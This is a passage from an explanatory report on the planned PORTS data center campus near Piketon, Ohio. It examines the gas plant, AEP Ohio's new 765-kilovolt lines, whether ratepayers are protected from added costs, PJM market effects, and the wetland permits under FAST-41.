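If the gas plant opens late, OpenAI's first building should still be able to start operating on power from AEP's network, but the later buildings would be delayed.

### Will the other 7.4 GW follow?

Soon after the announcement, ClearView predicted that equipment shortages and long waits for grid connections would constrain the project more than money would. This prediction has held up fairly well for the plant. Japan's lenders have steadily increased their commitments, while the developer still needs permits, a pipeline and a connection agreement with PJM, which had not heard of the project before the government announced it. The prediction fits the data centers less well, since SB Energy has had to postpone its share sale.

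O'Connell's prediction that the plant will shrink or disappear after Trump leaves office is still untested. The signed lease and the growing Japanese loans make the project less likely to be abandoned completely, but they do little to protect the later phases, for which SB Energy has announced no applications or turbine purchases.

Hogan compared the rush to build gas plants to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when power companies built too many and some went bankrupt. He expects AI data centers to become more efficient and better at cutting their power use when supplies are short. OpenAI's 20-year lease partly addresses this objection by giving the plant a likely customer. More efficient chips also might not reduce the campus's demand, because OpenAI could use the saved power to do more computing in the same buildings, as companies have generally done so far.

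Building in phases also lets the developer stop after 2 or 4 GW if demand falls and still have a useful plant, as long as it has not already paid for the remaining turbines. The greatest risk is a half-finished combined-cycle plant with no customer.

### The plants Ohio approved in November

On 19 November, the Power Siting Board approved two other large gas plants for data centers. The Fairfield Energy Center would have 1,350 MW of gas generation and 1,040 MW of batteries on 122 acres, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). The 800 MW Ashville Energy Center in Pickaway County would supply only the data center campus next to it, according to J News Network's *State approves 800 MW gas plant to power Ashville data center campus* (2026).

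Both plants are "behind the meter", meaning they would supply their customers directly and have no connection to the grid. Their developers can avoid PJM's long review and do not need new transmission lines. But if a turbine fails, the data center cannot draw on the grid, so it must rely on the developers' spare turbines or batteries, or cut its electricity use. The developers cannot sell surplus power to anyone else.

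The approvals show that the board is willing to let companies build gas plants of this size for data centers, even against strong local opposition. Residents had filled a school cafeteria in Millersport in August, almost all of them to protest against the Fairfield plant, and Ohio voters approved nearly 20 local bans on data centers in November (Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*). The board has no authority over the data centers. In Waverly, Inside Climate News saw no sign of organized opposition in July, so local resistance is less likely to delay the siting case for the PORTS Energy Center.

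SB Energy could not easily copy the off-grid design. It plans 10 GW of generation for a campus that may draw 10 GW, which leaves no spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance at peak demand. It has also promised to offer surplus power to other customers. Covering outages and supplying other customers both require a grid connection, which for the later phases requires new 765-kilovolt lines that AEP Ohio has yet to build.

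## AEP Ohio's transmission lines and the promise of no added cost

The existing lines around Piketon can supply only the first 800 MW of the 10-gigawatt campus. AEP Ohio plans to add the rest through a $4.2 billion program of new lines and substations, which it announced in April 2026 and hopes to start building in early 2027. SB Energy has promised to pay for the program. The companies and the government have told Ohioans that the program will not raise their electricity bills, and some officials said it would lower them.

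### Three lines and a new substation

The new lines would meet at the Baku substation, off Wakefield Mound Road in Pike County. AEP Transmission's June fact sheet, *Piketon Area Improvements Project* (2026), covers only one line, which would run east from Baku to the Gavin substation in Cheshire. By December, AEP Transmission's web page for the program, *Piketon Area Improvements Project*, also listed a line south to Hanging Rock in Lawrence County and one north through Ross and Pickaway counties to Adkins.

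The Gavin line is the furthest along. AEP puts its cost at about $1.1 billion, according to Ohio Farm Bureau's *Jackson Pike Scioto Vinton counties, Ohio*. That leaves roughly $3.1 billion of the estimated $4.2 billion total for the other two lines and the substation upgrades. The total was estimated before the routes were set, so the final cost could be quite different. For the Hanging Rock project, AEP would build about 33 miles of new line and rebuild or move another 10 miles.

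AEP aims to have the Gavin line in service in late 2028. In March it said the site would begin receiving power in 2029, which leaves a little slack in the schedule.

### Why such a high voltage?

The power a line delivers is proportional to its voltage multiplied by its current, while the energy it loses as heat depends on the square of the current. Sending the same power at 765 kilovolts instead of 345 takes only 45 percent as much current. In wires of equal resistance, the loss falls to about a fifth:

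(345 ÷ 765)² ≈ 0.20

Higher voltage also saves land. One 765-kilovolt line can power two million homes, according to AEP Ohio, and lower-voltage lines carrying the same power would need a corridor nearly two football fields wider.

At 750,000 homes per gigawatt, a line that can supply two million homes carries about 2.7 GW. Three lines could deliver around 8 GW, or 5.3 GW if one failed. This is a cautious estimate, because short lines can carry more than long ones. It helps explain why AEP wants several lines, so that the grid can keep operating during an outage on one of them.

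The first 800 MW needs none of this, because the short 345-kilovolt lines from Don Marquis can carry it.

### The siting case and the people along the route

AEP needs the Ohio Power Siting Board's approval for each 765-kilovolt line. It has applied for the Gavin line, in case 26-0426-EL-BTX, and expects a decision in early 2027. The line would cross farmland and small communities in Pike, Jackson and Gallia counties on steel towers at least 155 feet tall. AEP wants a corridor 200 feet wide and 51 miles long, or about 1,240 acres.

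AEP chose its preferred route after public meetings in the spring and field surveys, Data Center Frontier reported. Inside Climate News had already found three comments in the case that spring. They urged the board to reject the line because it could damage farms and disrupt an Amish community.

The board scheduled a public hearing in Jackson for 27 October (Salley, 2026, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*). Three environmental groups that oppose the project, including Save Ohio Parks, planned information sessions beforehand, one at a brewery near the hearing site.

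Under Ohio law, the board has to find that a line is needed, that it does as little environmental harm as is reasonable, and that it serves the public interest. The question of need is unusual here because the line is for one customer. AEP would have little use for it if SB Energy never built the later phases, and the board will probably have to decide before SB Energy has financed those phases.

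The landowners have less bargaining power once the line is approved. If an owner refuses to sell an easement, which is a right to use part of the land, an Ohio utility can ask a court to impose one in return for compensation. No version of the promise to ratepayers addresses the effect on these families, who will live beside the line however much SB Energy pays for it.

### From "no cost" to lower bills

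The promise has had at least six wordings since March, and they don't all mean the same thing.

| Wording | Source | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| The grid investment comes "at no cost to the public" | Department of Energy, March | The public pays nothing for the lines |
| It will "help lower local utility rates" | Department of Energy, March | Customers end up better off than without the project |
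| The lines come "all without increasing customer rates" | AEP's chief executive, March | The lines do not raise regulated charges |
| The project will not increase electricity or gas bills | Energy Secretary Wright, reported by Inside Climate News | Neither bill rises, for any reason connected with the project |
| The project "has no impact on electricity bills for other Ohio residents" | AEP Transmission, June | Electricity bills stay exactly the same |
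| The costs "will not be shifted to Ohio or other ratepayers in the region" | OpenAI, August | SB Energy pays for the lines and upgrades that serve the data center |

AEP now gives a seventh, more careful version of the promise on its web page, where the customer's payment is meant "to help avoid increases to transmission rates". Transmission is only one part of the electricity bill, and the wording does not guarantee that its rates won't rise.

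A company can keep OpenAI's and AEP's narrower promises by signing a contract and paying. Wright's broader promise also depends on power and gas markets, which no company in the project controls. EnergyTech's *DOE Partners with Softbank and AEP Ohio* (2026) reported the broader promise almost as fact, stating that the project "will not cost utility customers in rate increases".

### How customers normally pay for a line

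A utility normally pays for a new line up front, then recovers the money, plus a profit, through customers' rates over several decades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, oversees those rates.

PJM decides whose customers pay for transmission lines. For each of the largest lines in its regional plan, it spreads half the cost across its whole territory and assigns the other half to the areas that use the line most. It submits these assignments to FERC as changes to its tariff. FERC's *Order on Cost Allocation Report and Tariff Revisions* (2024) resulted from one such filing. In July, FERC (2026) accepted revised assignments for the projects that PJM's board had approved in February.

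If a utility proposes a local line that the regional plan does not require, PJM calls it supplemental, and customers in the utility's own area pay its full cost. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents residential customers, has complained to FERC for three years about weak oversight of local lines. In that time, utilities including AEP planned more than $4.3 billion of these lines, according to Howland (2026), in *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*.

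These rules can leave ordinary customers paying for lines that data centers need. Elsewhere in Ohio, data centers are driving a $1.1 billion transmission project by a joint venture of AEP, FirstEnergy and another company, but the Consumers' Counsel says Ohio ratepayers will bear about 60 percent of the cost. Maryland's consumer advocate objected to an "impermissible transfer of risk onto ratepayers", according to Yahoo Finance's *AMP, ratepayer advocates oppose ROE, rates proposed for $1.1B AEP-FirstEnergy transmission project*.

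If financing, taxes, upkeep and profit came to 12 percent of the investment each year, a $4.2 billion program for the Piketon campus would cost roughly $500 million a year. Dividing that among AEP Ohio's nearly 1.5 million residential and business customers gives an average of about $340 each per year. PJM's normal rules would charge much of this to customers in other states, but the total would still be a large sum for the public to pay for one company's campus.

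### Ohio's shortcut through PJM

A new power plant normally joins a queue for PJM's approval to connect. PJM's engineers study the applicants in groups to find out what upgrades the grid would need. The latest group contains 220 GW of proposed generation, and another 55 GW has already cleared the process, according to *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026), written on behalf of power plant owners. Susan Tierney, the former regulator, warned in the spring that approval for the Ohio plant could take years.

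Ohio found a faster route by asking PJM to use the State Agreement Approach, a 2013 rule that lets a state propose a transmission project to advance its own policies. New Jersey had used the approach for offshore wind. On 13 October, PJM sent FERC a signed agreement to study the Piketon project, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026).

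Howland (2026) reported in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* that the study would jointly cover the new lines, about 10 GW of data center demand and about 10.2 GW of gas plants. The gas figure is 1 GW more than the 9.2 GW that Japan is to fund, which suggests that SB Energy's remaining 0.8 GW of generation will also burn gas.

According to Salley, the filing lists demand of roughly 9,570 MW. Adding the first 800 MW brings the total to about 10.4 GW, so PJM is probably studying only the later phases. The filing also places gas generation at the "Gavin" end of the line, but SB Energy's July map showed the plant at the other end, next to the old enrichment site. Some later plants may be near Gavin, or the filing may be referring to the point where the plants connect to the wider grid. If much of the power comes from Gavin, the campus can't use it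 until AEP finishes the line.

Studying the plants, lines and data center together makes engineering sense because each affects what the others need, but it's less fair to developers who have been waiting in the ordinary queue. In August, PJM had 183 other or earlier gas projects under study (PJM, 2026). PJM may soon offer everyone something similar. In November it proposed a single one-year review for large customers and generators, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

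A state can use the State Agreement Approach only if it "agrees to assume the cost of the project's build-out", according to PJM's *The State Agreement Approach* (2025). That protects customers in Pennsylvania or Virginia from paying for the lines, but Ohioans could still have to pay if the state accepted the cost and SB Energy did not cover it. The October agreement is only for a study, so Ohio has not necessarily taken on that cost yet.

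### The contract between SB Energy and AEP

SB Energy seems to have signed a contract with AEP. In October, AEP told investors that its contracted large loads had grown 22 percent to 84 GW, mainly because of a 10.4 GW SB Energy data center (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). AEP's public pages about the lines mention only the customer's commitment to pay and give no schedule, collateral or cancellation terms.

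The most important missing detail is when SB Energy pays. If it pays for each line during construction, other customers face little risk. If AEP finances the lines and SB Energy repays the cost through its rates, the public's protection depends on the contract and SB Energy's finances. AEP has raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion, partly to serve data centers. A utility usually expects to earn a return on this kind of spending over decades, so if the Piketon lines are in that plan, SB Energy is probably paying in installments.

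No single regulator approves the whole arrangement. The Siting Board decides where the lines may go, and FERC oversees transmission rates and PJM's agreements. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) regulates what AEP Ohio charges its retail customers, including any special rate for the campus.

### The data center tariff of 2025

AEP Ohio already has a rate designed for this problem. In July 2025, state regulators decided that data centers, rather than residential customers, should bear the costs and risks of new grid investments. Consumer advocates celebrated the ruling (Zuckerman, 2025, *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs*).

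The tariff applies to new data centers that need more than 25 MW. Its main terms are:

- **Minimum payments:** the customer pays for at least 85 percent of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less.
- **Contract length:** the obligation lasts up to 12 years, including as many as four years in which demand builds up.
- **Financial security:** the customer has to prove that it can pay, or provide collateral.
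- **Exit fee:** a customer that cancels its project has to pay to leave.

Under these terms, a campus with a full 10.4 GW contract would pay for at least 8.8 GW, even if OpenAI used only the first 800 MW. The minimum would be lower during the build-up years.

The campus is in AEP Ohio's territory and is more than 400 times the tariff's size threshold, so the tariff should apply unless regulators approve a special contract. The special rate that the Department of Energy described in March also covers power plants. AEP Ohio's tariff covers only the cost of delivering power, and customers in Ohio buy the electricity itself on a separate market.

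The promise's weak point is the length of the contract. Transmission lines often last 40 years or more. If AEP recovered the cost in equal parts over 40 years, it would have recovered only 30 percent after 12 years. To cover the whole cost, SB Energy would have to pay up front or sign a much longer contract. OpenAI's 20-year lease helps, but it is still shorter than the 40-year recovery period.

The state added more protections in August 2026, when PUCO ordered AEP Ohio to impose further requirements on data centers, according to *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* (Ford, 2026). That month, AEP also discussed an $8.4 million bill relief fund from five data center companies. The fund would help about 21,000 Ohioans, with roughly $400 each, according to *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026). It is too small to compensate AEP Ohio's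 other customers for a general rise in prices.

### What the Ratepayer Protection Pledge adds

The Department of Energy wrote in March that the project "complies with" the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which does not necessarily mean that SB Energy signed it. EnergyTech reported that American technology companies had signed the pledge but did not name them.

The pledge probably has little legal force. It is a promise to the White House rather than a contract with AEP Ohio's customers, so a customer whose bill went up would have no obvious way to enforce it. The department's announcement does not mention a penalty or a regulator responsible for checking compliance.

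The administration has some influence over SB Energy, because it controls the federal land and the Japanese money. It could also have written the promise into the lease. But a different administration will take office in January 2029, when most of the campus will still be unbuilt. From then on, the contract with AEP and the state's tariff will matter more.

The pledge, as the department describes it, also covers only "energy infrastructure improvements", so it would not prevent higher prices for power or gas even if every company kept it.

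### Line costs

The promise is most credible for the three new lines. AEP, OpenAI and the government have publicly said that SB Energy will pay for them, and state regulators already have a policy of charging data centers for such costs.

The promise is less certain to cover upgrades elsewhere. A campus of this size could overload lines and transformers far from Pike County, including some owned by other utilities. OpenAI's wording covers the upgrades "needed to serve the data center", which should include these, but the companies could disagree about which upgrades qualify. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's recent order on large customers did not settle who pays for such upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

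AEP presented the $156.6 million connection for the first 800 MW to PJM as a supplemental project, the category that AEP's own customers normally pay for. OpenAI's promise should cover it, but AEP's web page refers to the larger program and does not mention this project by name.

### Capacity prices

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest, and sets the price in an auction. All customers pay for this, including households that use no more power than before. In the December 2025 auction, the price reached a record $333.44 per megawatt-day, the maximum allowed, according to EUCI's *PJM approves $11.8 billion transmission plan*. At that price, a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak pays about $1 a day, or $365 a year.

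The full campus would pay about $1.3 billion a year for its share at the same price. That payment would not compensate other customers if the campus worsened the shortage and raised the price for everyone. PJM expects demand in the early 2030s to be 10 to 28 GW higher than it projected in 2024, and the campus's 10 GW equals the low end of that range.

New gas plants are the main protection, provided they open on time. The first phase could be a problem because the data center is due in 2028 and the first gas plant only by the end of that year, while PJM expects a capacity shortage from June 2028 to May 2029. PJM wants to hold an extra "backstop" procurement to fill the gap. In comments to FERC in August, PUCO argued that data centers should pay the whole cost. It was also worried that PJM's definition of large customers would include traditional manufacturers.

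A price cap also provides some protection. PJM (2026) told Ohio legislators that its board had decided to extend the cap for the two auctions that cover June 2028 to May 2030. But most of the campus would open after that.

Customers can end up paying for data centers that never open, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. Critics say unrealistic forecasts are already raising Ohio's power bills, according to Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*. AEP's contracted demand gives them reason to be suspicious, since its 84 GW, some of it outside PJM, equals about 45 percent of all the generating capacity PJM had at the end of 2025. PJM now plans to count large customers in its near-term forecasts only if they have made a financial commitment. That should remove many speculative projects, though probably not Piketon, since SB Energy already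 has a contract.

### Wholesale prices and the promised surplus

In a wholesale market, the grid operator generally uses the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive one it needs sets the price. A new data center raises the price because PJM has to turn to more expensive plants, while a new power plant lowers it. If the campus and its gas plants grow at the same pace, the two effects should roughly cancel out.

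The Department of Energy goes further and argues that SB Energy's surplus power will lower prices. This could happen for a while if the first 1.77 GW of gas plants opens before the second group of data centers, because almost 1 GW could then be available to other customers.

A lasting surplus seems unlikely. PJM is studying 10.2 GW of gas plants, slightly less than the 10.4 GW the campus could draw. PJM also credits gas plants with less than their full capacity because some break down in extreme weather. At an assumed 75 percent, 10.2 GW would count as about 7.7 GW, well short of what the full campus would need. OpenAI also probably won't leave much power unused, since it would have a strong incentive to keep its expensive chips running.

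The gas plants would also be large compared with those under construction across PJM, which totaled about 5.8 GW in January 2026, according to figures that PJM (2026) gave Ohio legislators. If SB Energy finishes its data centers but the gas plants fall behind, other developers could not easily supply the missing power.

The new lines are a stronger reason to expect lower bills than the surplus power is. When a line is full, PJM has to use more expensive plants on the far side of it. The market's independent monitor has found that this can raise prices considerably. New 765-kilovolt lines might relieve some of this congestion, but they will also carry power to a very large new customer, so the benefit to other customers is uncertain.

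### Gas prices

Mike Hogan of the Regulatory Assistance Project sees a "Sherman tank-sized hole" in the claim that the public will be protected. The plant and others like it will compete with households and older power plants for gas, and their owners will compete for scarce turbines. Hogan accepts that customers can avoid some of the effects, but told Inside Climate News that "it's goofy to think they can be protected from all or even most".

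Hogan is right that none of the protections cover gas prices. SB Energy can pay for all the transmission lines and still push up the price of gas. State regulators can't order a data center to compensate people who pay more for heating fuel as a result.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The full plant would burn gas equal to about a fifth of Ohio's output but only a little over 1 percent of the country's, and pipelines connect Ohio to a national market. This plant alone would probably have a modest effect, though dozens of data center plants together could have a large one.

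Higher gas prices would affect both heating and electricity bills. A home that burns 80,000 cubic feet of gas a year for heating would pay $80 more a year for each $1 increase in the price per thousand cubic feet. The same increase would add about 0.6 cents to the fuel cost of each kilowatt-hour from an efficient gas plant, which could add $60 a year to the electricity bill of a home using 10,000 kilowatt-hours. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show how household bills could rise even if the promise about transmission charges is kept.

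### Backup power

When SB Energy's gas plants break down, the campus will rely on the region's reserves, which SB Energy would help pay for through its capacity charges. SB Energy has promised to cut its power use or supply backup power in emergencies.

This commitment has become more important because FERC has rejected most of PJM's own plan for connecting data centers. In January, PJM proposed "connect and manage", one of four measures described in RMI's *What PJM States Can Do for Affordable Reliable Electricity* (2026). Data centers that did not bring enough new generation would be able to connect, but PJM could reduce their supply during shortages. In October, FERC said the resulting plan intruded on the states' authority and seemed discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

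PJM can tell a utility to reduce demand but cannot legally choose which customers lose power, a view Canary Media had reported before the ruling. In Ohio, AEP Ohio and its state regulators make that choice. They could require the campus to disconnect first, but until they do, households depend on SB Energy keeping its promise.

### If the campus stops halfway

If SB Energy abandoned the later phases after AEP finished the $1.1 billion Gavin line, annual costs at 12 percent of the line's price would be about $130 million. If SB Energy had already paid for the line, Ohio would have a strong new line at no charge. If SB Energy was paying in installments, AEP would first collect the minimum payments, the exit fee and any collateral. AEP might then ask regulators to let it charge other customers for the rest.

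PUCO's stated policy is against that, and FERC could also refuse. But AEP would have an argument if other customers had begun to use the line. Collateral matters most in this situation because the tenant might fail at the same time as the developer. NVIDIA's guarantee contains no promise to AEP's ratepayers.

The gas plants pose less direct risk to utility customers. Japan's lenders and the US government would take the first losses, and AEP Ohio could not simply add the cost of the plants to its rates. But politicians can change who pays. A 2019 Ohio law made customers across the state subsidize the two OVEC coal plants built to power the old enrichment plant. The payments continued until 2025, more than two decades after Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium.

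## Wetland, water and federal permits for the data center

The Ohio Power Siting Board decides whether to approve the gas plant and AEP's lines, but it has no authority over the data center buildings. Those buildings need an environmental review mainly because SB Energy wants to fill wetlands and streams on the private land. Filling them requires a federal permit, which requires several other reviews. A building that avoided wetlands and streams would need far fewer approvals.

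### Who has to approve what

The two main agencies are the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA). Sections 401 and 404 in the table are parts of the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution.

| Approval | Who decides | What it covers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 permit | Army Corps of Engineers | Filling streams and wetlands under federal protection | Pending |
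| Environmental assessment | Army Corps of Engineers | The project's effects on its surroundings | Pending |
| Endangered species consultation | US Fish and Wildlife Service | Bats that may live on the land | Probably complete |
| Section 401 certification | Ohio EPA | Whether the work would meet state water quality standards | Pending |
| Level 2 isolated wetland permit | Ohio EPA | Wetlands outside federal protection | Pending |
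| Construction stormwater authorization | Ohio EPA | Muddy runoff from grading | Approved |

SB Energy applied to the Corps for an individual permit, the type for projects too damaging to qualify for the Corps' standard nationwide permits. Before issuing it, the Corps needs the results of four reviews:

1. The Corps studies the environmental effects. It has to write an environmental assessment or a longer environmental impact statement unless the work falls into an exempt category, according to PolicyRisk's *Army Corps Corrects Its Environmental Permit Rulebook Midstream*, an automated summary of the federal rule.
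2. The Fish and Wildlife Service considers whether the project would harm threatened species. SB Energy named the northern long-eared bat as one that might live there.
3. The Corps considers the effects on historic and cultural sites.
4. Ohio EPA certifies that the work would meet state standards, with or without conditions.

A delay in any of these can hold up the permit. For another project, the Permitting Dashboard, the federal website that tracks such reviews, listed the Corps' decision date as dependent on the environmental review. The Corps could not issue the permit if Ohio EPA refused certification. If the state does not act on a request within one year, it loses the right to refuse. PolicyRisk's *Ohio's Silence Auto-Approves Hydropower Water Certification* (2025) describes a case in which this happened. If the year began with SB Energy's application of 28 May, it will end in late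 May 2027.

The bats roost in trees in summer, so developers in Ohio usually have to cut trees between October and March. If the permit came after March, SB Energy might have to wait until the fall to clear some of the land.

In 2023, the Supreme Court limited the Clean Water Act's coverage of wetlands mostly to those with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. This has helped dozens of data centers skip the slower federal permits, according to *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026). Ohio has its own law for isolated wetlands, so SB Energy also needs a state permit for them.

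### What FAST-41 coverage does

The campus entered FAST-41 in June 2026 as the first project in the program's category for high-performance computing. SB Energy said the project qualified because it would cost more than $200 million, needed a federal environmental review and was not eligible for a shortened one.

FAST-41 coverage gives the company a public timetable for the federal reviews. If an agency needs more time, it has to ask the executive director of the Permitting Council, which runs the program. FAST-41 also shortens the time opponents have to sue over a federal approval from the usual six years to two.

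The program does not approve anything, and the agencies still have to apply the same environmental laws. It sets deadlines for state agencies only if the state chooses to take part. The dashboard lists only the Corps and the Fish and Wildlife Service as agencies with decisions to make, so Ohio's certification is probably not among the four processes it tracks. A slow decision in Ohio could delay the Corps' permit even if every federal review finished on time.

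### The September extension

In late November 2026, two of the four processes were complete and the target for finishing the other two was 29 January 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026). In August, the target had been late December.

The two unfinished processes are almost certainly the environmental assessment and the Corps permit. On 28 September, the Permitting Council's executive director extended the deadlines for both at the Corps' request. The completed ones are probably the bat consultation and the review of historic sites.

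The council said the company had redrawn the project's boundaries to avoid a cultural site (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). The Scioto valley has many ancient Native American earthworks, but neither the company nor the Corps told Forster what the site was. SB Energy said it had several reasons for removing the parcels, including that they did not connect well with the rest of the development.

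The area in the state permit application has since fallen from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500, but the planned campus may not be shrinking. SB Energy told Forster that it still planned 10 GW and that "not all projects are in this permit application".

### Ohio EPA's review

SB Energy's first state application, in May, contained two possible layouts. One had clusters of smaller buildings and would not have affected any streams or wetlands. The other had fewer clusters of much larger buildings and would have done the most damage. Forster reported that SB Energy preferred neither and planned to settle on a layout during the permitting process.

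In July, Ohio EPA found the application incomplete and asked for more information, according to Data Center Frontier. The missing layout may have been one reason. Ohio requires applicants to compare their preferred design with less harmful ones, and without a preferred design, the agency could not judge how much damage was avoidable.

By October the plans were more specific. *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026) reports that the project would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands in the Lower Scioto River watershed. The applicant was Portsmouth DevCo LLC, and Ohio EPA listed two related applications from the company. Salley also reports that state records from September and October describe the six buildings near Bobo Road and a separate computing project along Dutch Run Road.

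The type of permit gives some idea of how many acres of the 18 wetlands SB Energy would fill. In Ohio, a Level 2 permit is for filling more than half an acre of low-quality isolated wetlands, or between half an acre and three acres of medium-quality ones. The project would therefore not destroy a large area of good isolated wetland, but the permit type sets no limit for low-quality wetlands or for those under federal protection.

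Ohio EPA has approved larger losses for other data centers. On 10 June it allowed a developer to destroy 23.91 acres of wetlands for a 792-acre campus in neighboring Scioto County, according to the Free Press, a Columbus outlet critical of the decision. The agency's director, John Logue, determined that lowering water quality in the watershed was "necessary". Ohio EPA will probably approve SB Energy's application too, perhaps with conditions.

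The agency held a public meeting on SB Energy's application at the Pike County YMCA in Waverly on 4 November and accepted written comments until 12 November. It sent the company its own comments on 20 November, so the state still had questions about the application ten weeks before the federal target date.

### Two buildings out of 17

SB Energy asked for FAST-41 coverage of several data center buildings and gas plants. When the Permitting Council announced the coverage, it described a 10 GW complex. The dashboard entry is now much narrower:

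| Document | What it covers | Private land |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy's request for FAST-41 coverage | Several data center buildings and gas plants | About 2,700 acres |
| First Ohio EPA application, May | Several data center buildings and gas plants | About 1,016 acres |
| Ohio EPA application, November | Only some of the company's projects | Less than 500 acres |
| Federal dashboard, November | Two data center buildings | About 1,300 acres |

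The state and federal areas may differ because the state figure covers only certain parcels, or because the dashboard does not yet reflect all the changes.

SB Energy's contracts with OpenAI cover 17 buildings, nine with a combined 4,248 MW of IT capacity and eight with 3,776 MW. That is 472 MW per building. The two buildings on the dashboard would therefore have about 944 MW, or 12 percent of the total, and the six near Bobo Road would have about 35 percent.

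Reviewing a large project in parts can hide its total effect. The Corps might find that two buildings would not significantly affect traffic, noise or wildlife, and then reach the same conclusion about the next two, even though the full campus could have a significant effect. A finding of significant effect would require an environmental impact statement, for which federal law allows two years, compared with one year for an environmental assessment. A two-year review begun in June 2026 would have ended in mid-2028, the year OpenAI expects its first capacity.

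No agency is reviewing the environmental effects of the whole campus. The Energy Department exempted the lease of the 189 acres and the survey of that land from detailed review. State agencies are considering the gas plant and the transmission lines separately. PJM's study covers almost all of the planned power demand and generation but is limited to the grid.

Whether this is legal depends largely on whether each part would make sense without the others. SB Energy describes the campus as "multiple standalone projects," which fits that test well. The first 800 MW can run mainly on AEP's existing network, so the first phase could operate even if SB Energy built nothing else. The later buildings depend on new plants and lines, which makes them harder to treat as separate. But in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies do not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges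 should generally defer to agencies on the scope of a review. A lawsuit over the two-building assessment would therefore be difficult to win.

Another argument for reviewing the campus in parts is that SB Energy has not finished designing it, so assessing all 17 buildings now would involve a lot of guesswork. The Corps could partly solve this problem by estimating the total effects now and studying each group of buildings in detail later.

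Some later buildings may not need a federal review. The first layout in the May application shows that SB Energy could arrange smaller buildings to avoid streams and wetlands, in which case it would not need a Corps permit or the assessment that comes with it.

The state could also lose influence over later phases. In January 2026 the federal government proposed new rules for Section 401 certifications. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) responded that states had used these certifications for decades to approve or reject projects. In mid-November the Senate was debating a permitting bill that would generally reduce states' power under the Clean Water Act, according to the climate news site Heatmap.

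### Is the review rushed?

If the Corps meets its January target, it will have taken eight months to decide on the permit. It aims to decide most individual permits within four months of receiving a complete application, but few of those applications involve a campus this large or an applicant that changes its project area during the review.

SB Energy is also preparing the land before the review ends. In mid-November it told Forster that it was beginning to grade a limited area where the work would not disturb waterways and the company already had the necessary permits. It expected to start construction of the first 800 MW before the end of the year, a month before the federal target date. The company can legally work on land outside the permit's scope, but the more it builds there, the harder it becomes for the Corps to insist on a different layout.

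The public has had trouble following the process. *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026), a report by the local radio station WBEX, says anyone could be "confused and bewildered" by it. The reporter had heard of an Ohio EPA hearing at a Piketon hotel on 12 November, could not confirm it and later concluded that the agency had probably rescheduled it. A Power Siting Board hearing on a power plant in the county was due on 10 December. Residents could comment on the wetlands at one meeting and the power plant at another, but neither meeting covered the whole campus.

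The Permitting Council responds that a coordinated schedule makes the process easier to follow without weakening it. Its executive director, Emily Domenech, promised in June that the project would move "efficiently and transparently" through federal permitting. The council wrote in September that the change in the project area had significantly reduced the impact on sensitive cultural resources. The Corps did not respond to Forster's questions.

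The agencies can reasonably defend the speed of the assessment, since they extended the schedule when the project changed and SB Energy moved its plans away from a cultural site. Their defense of its scope is weaker, because even a slow and careful assessment of two buildings would reveal little about the other 15.

### How the cooling would work

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer chip turns into heat. Most data centers remove this heat by evaporating water, according to the federal EPA. Chilled water carries the heat out of the computer rooms and passes it to a second loop of water, which flows to a cooling tower, according to the Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers*. Some of the water evaporates there, carrying the heat away, and the operator has to keep replacing it.

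OpenAI said the Ohio data center would use closed-loop, air-cooled systems. These lose very little water because the same liquid circulates between the computers and outdoor equipment, where fans cool it much as in a car radiator.

A rough calculation shows how much this could save. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and 8 IT-GW would produce 192 million kilowatt-hours of heat in a day:

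192 million ÷ 2.5 ≈ 77 million gallons a day

That is almost twice what the Portsmouth site's two well fields can supply, and more than four times what Google's data centers worldwide consumed on an average day in 2023, based on figures from the power industry research institute EPRI. Actual use would be lower in cold weather or when the computers were less busy, but the campus could hardly operate at full size with ordinary cooling towers.

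However, cooling without evaporation can use more electricity. EPRI notes that it may raise a data center's PUE, the ratio of total power to computing power. If air cooling raised the campus's PUE from 1.15 to 1.25, the campus would need another 0.8 GW, as much as the whole first phase.

Generating that electricity can also take water. Dave Strifling, a water law expert at Marquette University, argues that closed-loop cooling simply shifts water use to power plants, according to WisBusiness' *While data centers are touting closed-loop cooling systems* (2026). In Ohio the shift would probably be small. Based on the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative's estimate of 8 million gallons a day per gigawatt, gas plants with cooling towers would take about 6.4 million gallons a day to generate an extra 0.8 GW, less than a tenth of what the data center would save. The gas plants' total water use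 is a bigger concern, and OpenAI's water promises cover only the data center.

### Where the water would come from

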